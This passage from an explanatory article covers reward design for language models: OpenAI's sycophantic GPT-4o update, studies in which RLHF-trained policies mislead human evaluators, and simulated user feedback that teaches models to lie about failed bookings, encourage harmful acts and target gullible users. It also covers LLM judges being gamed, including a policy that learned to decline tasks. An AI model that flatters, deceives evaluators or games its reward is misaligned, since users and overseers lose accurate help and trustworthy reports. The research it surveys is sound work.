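On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that the company started withdrawing it four days later. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear when the facts or the users' own interests call for something else. Part of the reward used to train this version came from users themselves, whereas the biases towards length and confident tone came from annotators comparing responses.

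### The update and the decision to release it

OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. To update GPT-4o, the company fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of ideal responses and then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Developers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model.

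The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations) and the freshness of the data. It also added a reward signal computed from clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had already used such clicks in training, but this additional signal was new. The company did not give the signal's formula or weight.

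Before release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Live comparison (an A/B test) | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
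| Expert testers | Impressions of staff who spent a long time talking to the model | Some disliked the change in tone and style or felt the behaviour was "slightly off"; sycophancy was not explicitly flagged |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The metrics were good, but a few testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision.

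The live comparison was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the comparison.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which it said reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

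Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

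### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI knew that the update had made the model more sycophantic, that the update included a new thumbs reward, and that its tests had missed the problem. It was much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together caused the increase in sycophancy. It believed that these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. Neither post reports a training run that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed.

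The explanation is plausible, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering response 0.1 less than a frank one, while the thumbs signal gives it 0.2 more. If the primary signal has weight $w$ and the thumbs signal $1-w$, flattery gains

$$-0.1\,w + 0.2\,(1 - w) = 0.2 - 0.3\,w$$

Flattery lowers the reward by 0.04 at $w = 0.8$ and by 0.01 at $w = 0.7$, but raises it by 0.02 at $w = 0.6$. Starting from $w = 0.8$, two changes that each lower $w$ by 0.1 would therefore both pass when tested separately, but together they would make training favor flattery.

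OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later evidence makes a broad effect more likely. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before messages designed to invite undue agreement. Across 14 models, the share of responses that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in one and by 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. The profiles were synthetic, though, and ChatGPT's memory may be sparser or noisier.

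### Approval is already a proxy

A thumbs-up records that someone liked a response shortly after reading it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: what the developer wants, such as correctness; the verdict of a human evaluator with limited time; and the automatic reward that imitates this verdict in training. The overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues describe what happens when the automatic reward differs from the labels it was trained on. Sycophancy can arise even when the automatic reward matches the human verdict perfectly, because that verdict differs from what the developer wants.

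Suppose people show ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw. If it praises the plan, 70% of them approve, and if it points out the flaw, 50% do. A perfect predictor of approval gives these responses rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, so reinforcement learning makes praise more probable. More feedback, a larger preference model or an ensemble would estimate these rates more precisely, but praise would still get the higher reward. Retraining on new feedback wouldn't help either, because the next group of users also prefers praise.

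*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons people approve of responses that are bad for them. Validation is pleasant, and harm may appear only later. Users also can't see everything an assistant does, so they may not know whether a booking went through. Some may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

### How strongly preferences favour agreement

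The percentages in the business-plan example are invented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the real effect in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human comparisons by the AI company Anthropic, and GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using these features predicted people's choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

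Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant. In 266 prompts, a user stated a misconception and asked for comment. The preference model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was hard because each agreeing response was the one that another preference model rated best out of 4,096 samples.

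During reinforcement learning with this preference model, Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways. It tailored its feedback more to what the user liked, and it repeated the user's errors more often. Using the same preference model for best-of-$n$ sampling from a different model reduced the repetition of errors. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement depends on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers acted as users, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons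 from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

Much of this preference is harmless, because people often choose agreement when the user is right. It is worrying when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since its voters are also the users, so these figures somewhat support OpenAI's suspicion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the data.

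*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy. It tested three open models, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, on three sycophancy benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a benchmark of social advice, most of the increase came before preference training. One model's score rose from 41.2% to 76.6% between pretraining and the end of supervised fine-tuning.

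This weakens the general claim that preference rewards create sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-4o. The open models learned from fixed sets of comparisons rather than from new responses scored by a preference model, and none had a reward from live users. However, OpenAI's updates also include new supervised fine-tuning, so some of the change in GPT-4o may have come from there.

### Evaluators who were paid to be right

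Persuasion, like flattery, can gain approval without improving quality. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference training produces persuasion, using two tasks with gold answers that they withheld from the evaluators. They used PPO to train two policies with 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

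They then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They paid the judges more for correct verdicts. The table shows how the verdicts changed after the policy was trained. The last two columns cover only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
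|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: model of careful human verdicts on this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers: model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the trained policies became better at making wrong answers look right. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and kept their arguments consistent. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tend to write. One wrong program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained policy's wrong attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

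Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so lack of effort does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and the policy misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was probably the cause. But the policies were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better.

### Training on simulated thumbs

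A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues came closest to reproducing a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training. In each round, language models acted as users and rated their conversations with the latest policy, which then trained on the best-rated and worst-rated ones. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs ratings better than methods that need pairs because it can use good and bad examples separately.

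Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the policy encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the policy told users that the booking had succeeded, because reporting the failure brought bad ratings.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and these users were described in their backgrounds as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% properly. An average over all users would hardly change as a result.

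These results show what optimisation can find if such users exist, but not how common they are, because Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings. GPT-4o's sycophancy was also much less selective, which is one reason OpenAI could notice it within days.

### Ratings of flattery, and newer models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later tested the effects of flattering responses in three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those who received affirmation became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.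 In a 2025 preprint of the same work, participants rated the quality of the affirming responses about 9% higher, both in this experiment and in one with imagined conflicts.

Making a model more flattering does not always raise users' approval of it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four system prompts and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, and the model's final accuracy was 81.9% under a prompt that put accuracy first, compared with 59.6% under its default behaviour. Participants nevertheless rated the accurate version lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction. The two prompts that asked for more flattery did not rate significantly higher than the default, which was already fairly sycophantic. The accurate version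 may also have sounded colder, and the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of disagreement.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. People's ratings of quality rose from critical responses to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell when the flattery became overt. A reward that predicted approval perfectly should therefore favour a warm, agreeable assistant over a gushing one. GPT-4o may have gone past that point because its reward predicted approval imperfectly, so overoptimisation added to the bias in people's approval. OpenAI has not published the measurements needed to check this.

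Newer models are not clearly less sycophantic. Every model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend by release date since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user applied pressure over five messages. Without special instructions, the models tended to give in as the pressure continued. The test is harsher than ordinary use because they favoured scenarios in which another model had already failed, and a single bad clause could count as a failure. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models on single messages without a user profile, rates of undue agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across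 models. Some developers have therefore largely avoided sycophancy under light pressure.

### Better instructions, delayed feedback and separate tests

Better instructions to raters seem to help with only part of the problem, so collecting the wrong feedback and running too few tests may not fully explain what went wrong at OpenAI. The small margin in Community Alignment suggests that people reward undue agreement less when the task asks them to consider values and the annotators are more varied, although the datasets also differ in other ways. But instructions can't supply knowledge that a rater lacks. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wanted to be right and had money at stake, yet they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

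When a language model does the rating, its instructions can also increase undue agreement, because a criterion such as "supportiveness" can easily turn into a reward for agreeing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with judges whose criteria emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and compared it with policies whose judges favoured the opposite. For all 20 values, the emphasis produced more undue agreement, by an average of 3 points. However, they had selected those values because they expected this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

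Delayed feedback, which OpenAI said it would emphasise, should help when users will discover the truth anyway, such as when someone learns at the airport that their booking never existed. It helps less when the advice changes the person who later gives the rating. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users asked about a harmful action, decided whether to take it, and then continued the conversation. Those who took it had a good experience and gave better ratings, so the policy learned to leave out the risks and encourage more users to take the action. The delay was only one turn of conversation, and Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also wanted to return to the chatbot that had affirmed them, so counting return visits as long-term satisfaction could reward flattery again. No experiment described here has trained a model on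 judgements that real users made weeks later.

Separate tests are the most convincing of these remedies for a case like GPT-4o, where the change was broad enough for users and testers to notice but OpenAI had no test for it. A test that stays out of training can block a release without becoming another target for the policy. It would be much less reliable against a policy that behaves badly only with certain users. In the experiment with 2% exploitable users, scores on standard sycophancy benchmarks did not change. Adding general safety data to training improved benchmark scores in the therapy setting without removing the harmful behaviour. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking policy from lying, but it then began to talk users out of booking.

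A test also has to distinguish sycophancy from kindness. Pulipaka and colleagues score the two separately because a benchmark that counts sympathy as flattery gives cold models better scores. When they instructed models to put accuracy first, the models gave in to users less often but became more dismissive of their feelings. Pulipaka and colleagues also conclude that no training method has yet been established as a fix, citing work in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy. A release test can keep a bad update from reaching users, but the developer still has to find a reward that produces a better one.

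## Language models as judges of fiction

Fiction has no gold answer, but most readers can say which of two stories they prefer. A language model acting as a judge can make many such comparisons. Unlike a preference model, it can follow instructions in a prompt without special training. It can also write out its reasons before it decides. In a 2026 experiment on fiction, judges that did so were more accurate than judges that didn't, but using them as the reward usually produced a worse policy.

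### How a judge compares two stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) gave their judges a writing instruction and two stories, labelled A and B, and asked which story fulfilled the instruction better. An answer-only judge replies with just the letter, while a reasoning judge writes an analysis of the two stories before giving the letter.

Without special training, judges agree with people about fiction only a little more often than chance. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on pairs of creative texts with known human preferences. GPT-5.2 matched the human choice 53% of the time. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, matched it 62% of the time without reasoning and 64% with it. Adding criteria to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57% but barely changed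 Qwen3-32B's.

A judge may also favour a story because of its place in the prompt, an error known as position bias. The simplest test is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the two verdicts contradicted each other for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 44% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first position's share of wins differed from one half by between 0.002 and 0.192 across 21 judges, so the most biased judge chose one position about 69% of the time. Reasoning judges had less position bias, but most still had some.

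The direction and strength of the bias also depend on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at pairs of summaries for which a judge picked the same position in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in 794 of 795 such pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106.

Position bias matters more in training than these averages suggest. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found it mostly in pairs of similar quality, and two stories sampled from one policy for the same prompt are often of similar quality. Raychev and colleagues therefore show the judge every pair in both orders. A verdict counts as +1 if it favors one story and −1 if it favors the other, regardless of order, and the trainer discards the pair if the two verdicts sum to zero. An unreadable verdict counts as zero, so a single readable verdict is enough to keep a pair. This method doubles the number of calls to the judge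 and removes pairs decided only by position. It doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for ornate prose, because they affect the verdict in both orders.

### Online DPO

To train a policy on such verdicts, Raychev and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023. DPO needs to know only which of two responses is better. For a preferred story $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

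$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for a preference model, but it replaces the score with $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained policy to the starting policy. Lowering the loss makes the preferred story more probable, relative to the starting policy, than the rejected one.

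The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the push weakens. Suppose training has raised the probability of every token in a 500-token preferred story by 2% and left the rejected story's probability unchanged, so that $\Delta$ is about 10. The push from this pair is then 54% of its initial strength with $\beta = 0.1$, and 90% with $\beta = 0.02$, the value in most of these experiments. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from where it started.

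Ordinary DPO works through a fixed set of comparisons. In online DPO, each step needs new ones:

1. The current policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts.
2. The judge compares each pair in both orders.
3. The trainer drops the pairs without a winner and updates the policy on the rest.

The judge therefore faces the same drift in what it has to assess as a frozen preference model does.

### Ten judges and a reference evaluator

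The design resembles Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiment, with judges in place of preference models. It starts from LitBench, which pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. The story with more votes counts as preferred, and filters on vote margin, posting time and length remove the less informative pairs.

Raychev and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs as an answer-only judge. On 1,000 other pairs, its verdicts matched the votes 79% of the time. They then used this model as the reference evaluator to relabel nearly 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels. At each size, they trained one answer-only judge through supervised fine-tuning to produce the right letter, and one reasoning judge through GRPO with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

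On the usual test, agreement with the reference evaluator, GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. Fine-tuning the same model on reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 64.7%. At every size, the reasoning judge was more accurate than the answer-only judge.

The reasoning judges also got a bonus for being right in both orders, but it had no effect. It doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group and left the wrong ones at 0, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled it out.

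The judges then supplied the rewards for training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the policy wrote new stories for a fixed set of prompts. The reference evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and the results were used to give each stage an Elo rating, which is a Bradley–Terry score on the scale used in chess. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 300 means 85%.

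The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with an answer-only judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Lead of answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
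| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and its average lead across all eight was 126 points. Five of the intervals are entirely above zero. The intervals were computed by resampling the stored comparisons from one training run per judge for each entry, so they leave out variation between runs, which could be considerable.

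### How the policies rose and fell

The runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges of the same size show that the problem was overoptimisation. In a separate set of ratings, not comparable with those used for the table, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same steps, its rating from the judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,971. The policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961.

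The final figure of 501 is noisy. Ten steps earlier the policy was at 577, and a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 over the same ten steps. Changes of about 100 points between neighbouring snapshots may therefore mean little, but a fall of 300 is harder to attribute to noise. Across all eight settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between peak and end with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges.

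Larger policies declined sooner under a reasoning judge. With the judge held at 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the largest at about step 130. Gao and colleagues found almost no such effect, but they measured how far the policy had moved rather than how many steps it had trained, and a stronger policy may move the same distance in fewer steps.

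Raychev and colleagues also saved copies of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge during its training and used each one to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step copy produced a better policy than training with the 300-step copy. Selecting the judge by accuracy would therefore have led to a worse policy, although this is a single comparison without repeated runs.

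Accuracy on a fixed set can mislead in this way for two reasons that follow from the loss. First, when the judge ranks a pair wrongly, the update changes in proportion to the gradient of $\Delta$ for that pair, which differs in size and direction from pair to pair. Two judges that are wrong equally often can therefore produce different policies. Second, discarding contradictory verdicts leaves each judge with a different selection of pairs. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they had not kept the data needed to measure either effect.

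Using a larger judge helped more consistently, at least among the answer-only judges. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, a run's five best ratings averaged 1,467 with a judge of the same size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. A judge larger than the policy is therefore worth using. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

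Over this length of training, keeping the policy close to its starting point lowered quality on balance, as measured by the reference evaluator. In a sweep with an answer-only judge, the highest rating was 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$ and only about 378 at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Is reasoning to blame?

The experiment can't establish that judges of fiction should not reason, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. A fairer test would train both kinds with GRPO, or both with supervised fine-tuning.

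The choice of reference evaluator is a more serious problem. It was an answer-only Qwen3 model with supervised fine-tuning, like the judges that did well. If the evaluator and these judges score unfamiliar text in the same way, an answer-only judge will push its policy towards stories that the evaluator scores highly, whether or not people would like them. The reasoning judges' higher accuracy does not rule this out, because it was measured on stories by people, not on stories by a policy late in training. Raychev and colleagues suggest comparing the reference evaluator with the original Qwen3-32B on stories from early and late in training, to see whether fine-tuned judges revert to the preferences of the model they came from.

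They did try another evaluator, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, on the best snapshots from two settings. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show which policy is better but suggests a smaller advantage than the Elo leads in the table imply. Those leads imply that the answer-only side should win about 68% of comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% with 14-billion-parameter ones. The other evaluator preferred it in 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%), and both implied rates lie outside the 95% intervals for these results. Some shrinkage was likely because the reference evaluator had chosen which snapshots to compare, but much of the lead still seems to reflect that evaluator's particular preferences.

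The ratings also call for caution because they don't reflect repetition across stories. When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best snapshot began with the same line. The judge and the reference evaluator both compare stories in pairs, so neither can detect how often an opening recurs across the full set, though a reader who asked for ten stories would notice at once.

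An experiment on general instructions had the opposite result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference evaluator and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. Policies trained by answer-only judges overoptimised and their scores from the reference evaluator fell, while the scores of policies trained by reasoning judges kept rising.

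Those reasoning judges, however, had first learned to reproduce the reference evaluator's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the judges with GRPO alone, the policies overoptimised as they had with answer-only judges. This agrees with the results of Raychev and colleagues, who also trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone. In both experiments, the successful judges were those whose training most resembled the reference evaluator's, which used answers alone in Raychev and colleagues' experiment and long reasoning in Liu and colleagues'. Similarity to the evaluator therefore explains both results better than any general advantage or disadvantage of reasoning.

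A judge's accuracy was again a poor predictor of how highly the policies trained with it would be rated. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference evaluator, an answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, but only training against the reasoning judge produced policies that the evaluator rated highly. Those ratings didn't show that the policies wrote well, because judges can reward answers that have almost no content. The policy that Liu and colleagues inspected had learned to decline the task in a way that two different judges scored highly.

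### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A more accurate judge can give a worse reward, and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at the judge's reasons to understand why. In its example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply, but does so because it has bullet points. An accuracy test counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on many such verdicts learns to write bullet points.

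Lai and colleagues compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. They then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy improved across general, scientific and programming tasks with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated sharply with RRM-32B. On one benchmark, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 59% for RRM-32B.

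Two judges are too few to prove that poor reasons caused the collapse, but a possible remedy is to reward judges for their reasons too. Lai and colleagues gave judges a reward of 1 only if both the verdict and the reasons were right. For a judge with 14 billion parameters, this reduced the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons to 29%, whereas rewarding the verdict alone raised it from 40% to 47%. Accuracy was nearly the same under both rewards, at 76.3% and 75.5%, and policies trained by the new judges did better. The method depends on one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided in the tests whether a judge's reasons matched them. A single reference explanation is harder to defend for fiction, because good readers may like a story for different reasons.

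Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges only for their verdicts, so the same weakness could explain their results. They call this a hypothesis and did not examine the judges' reasons.

In mathematics, a stricter remedy is to have the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and then have the trainer compare the two answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), two rounds of DPO raised the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted from 65% to 89%, but with this remedy the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The remedy can't be used for fiction because a story has no solution that the judge could work out beforehand.

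### Scores for a whole group

Online DPO uses two stories at a time, but GRPO needs a score for every rollout in a group. The judge can be asked to score each rollout out of ten, but these scores tend to bunch together, so they do little to distinguish the rollouts. Another option is to have the judge compare each rollout with a reference response, each labeled with a letter, and to use the probability it assigns to the rollout's letter as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, point out that once a judge has written its reasons, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, so a narrow win and a clear one get almost the same reward.

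They count wins instead. In a group of eight rollouts, the judge compares all 28 pairs, and each rollout's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. The verdicts can contradict each other. For example, if the judge votes eight times on each pair, A might beat B by 7 to 1, B beat C by 6 to 2, and C beat A by 5 to 3. Wang and colleagues look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. In this example, it is A, then B, then C, which contradicts eight votes. The next best ranking is C, then A, then B, which contradicts ten.

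With 8-billion-parameter judges, a policy trained by counting wins scored 38.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.8% using letter probabilities and 33.2% using a preference model trained on the same comparisons. Wang and colleagues also compared each rollout with fixed "anchor" responses from an earlier policy, which gave 39.4%, or 41.3% with eight votes per comparison.

*ArenaRL* (2026) saves comparisons by running a tournament and turning places into rewards. With $N$ rollouts, the one in place $k$, counting from 0 for the winner, gets

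$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{N-1}$$

Ranking gives evenly spaced rewards however close the stories are in quality. In a group of eight, the top story always gets an advantage of about 1.53 and the bottom one about −1.53, even if all eight are equally good and the order is noise. Marks out of ten can instead hide real differences, because the policy learns nothing from a group whose stories all get the same mark.

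*Tournament Style RL* rewards each response with the share of matches it wins against a small, ranked set of reference answers that stays fixed throughout training. An occasional wrong verdict therefore changes the reward only slightly. The method beat existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. Such human comparisons are rare in this area, and they make the paper's evidence stronger than a judge's ratings alone would. A drawback of the design is that if the policy learns to beat every reference answer, all its rollouts get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.

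*RankBuffer* (2026) deals with this by adding the policy's responses to the anchors as the policy improves. The judge places each rollout between two anchors in one step, and compares rollouts directly only if they fall between the same two anchors. Updating the anchors had mixed results. It raised the average score on four benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 when the initial anchors came from a public dataset, but lowered it from 56.5 to 55.3 when they came from the policy's first rollouts.

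*RankBuffer* also compares several methods using the same 8-billion-parameter policy and the same judge.

| How a rollout gets its reward | Average of four benchmarks | Writing benchmark | Tokens read and written by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 53.1 | 65.4 | 25 million |
| Wins against the rest of the group | 57.7 | 68.7 | 201 million |
| Wins against seven fixed anchors | 51.6 | 64.8 | 201 million |
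| Place in an elimination tournament | 57.5 | 67.5 | 155 million |
| Place among stored anchors that change | 57.3 | 67.3 | 89 million |

Comparing rollouts with each other clearly beat scoring them out of ten, but used six to eight times as many tokens. The small differences among the three best methods could be due to chance. Fixed anchors did worst, although Wang and colleagues had found them about as good as rewarding wins within the group. The anchors here came from a public dataset rather than an earlier policy, so they may have been a poor match for the policy's writing. The judge used in training also graded all four benchmarks, which is a larger weakness of the table.

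None of these rewards discourages a policy from writing the same story repeatedly. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that does. Its method, PPR-GDE, splits a group of rollouts into random pairs and has the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, the method drops both rollouts from the update, so near-ties add less noise than in a full ranking. A loser gets a fixed penalty. A winner gets a fixed reward scaled by the ratio of the shortest winner's length to its own, so a winner twice as long as the shortest gets half as much.

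For the diversity term, a separate model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The term grows with a response's distance from the average of its subgroup, and it is zero for every response if all are about equally far from that average. Cao and colleagues tested the method on role-playing, in which a model answers in character, using policies of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They report better role-playing than with ordinary GRPO, and about 30% more clusters of distinct meaning in each group of responses.

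This term might not have prevented the repeated opening line in the fiction experiment. It compares responses to the same prompt, and a line they all share shifts every list of numbers in much the same direction, so the distances from the average hardly change. Penalising the line would require comparing stories written for different prompts.

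## Rubrics graded by a model in medicine and science

Rubrics suit medical advice better than fiction, because a doctor can list in advance what a good answer should contain. A model then marks each criterion separately instead of judging the answer as a whole. The model can still mark a criterion wrongly, and the rubric can omit something important. In 2026 experiments, policies exploited both weaknesses.

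### From evaluation to reward

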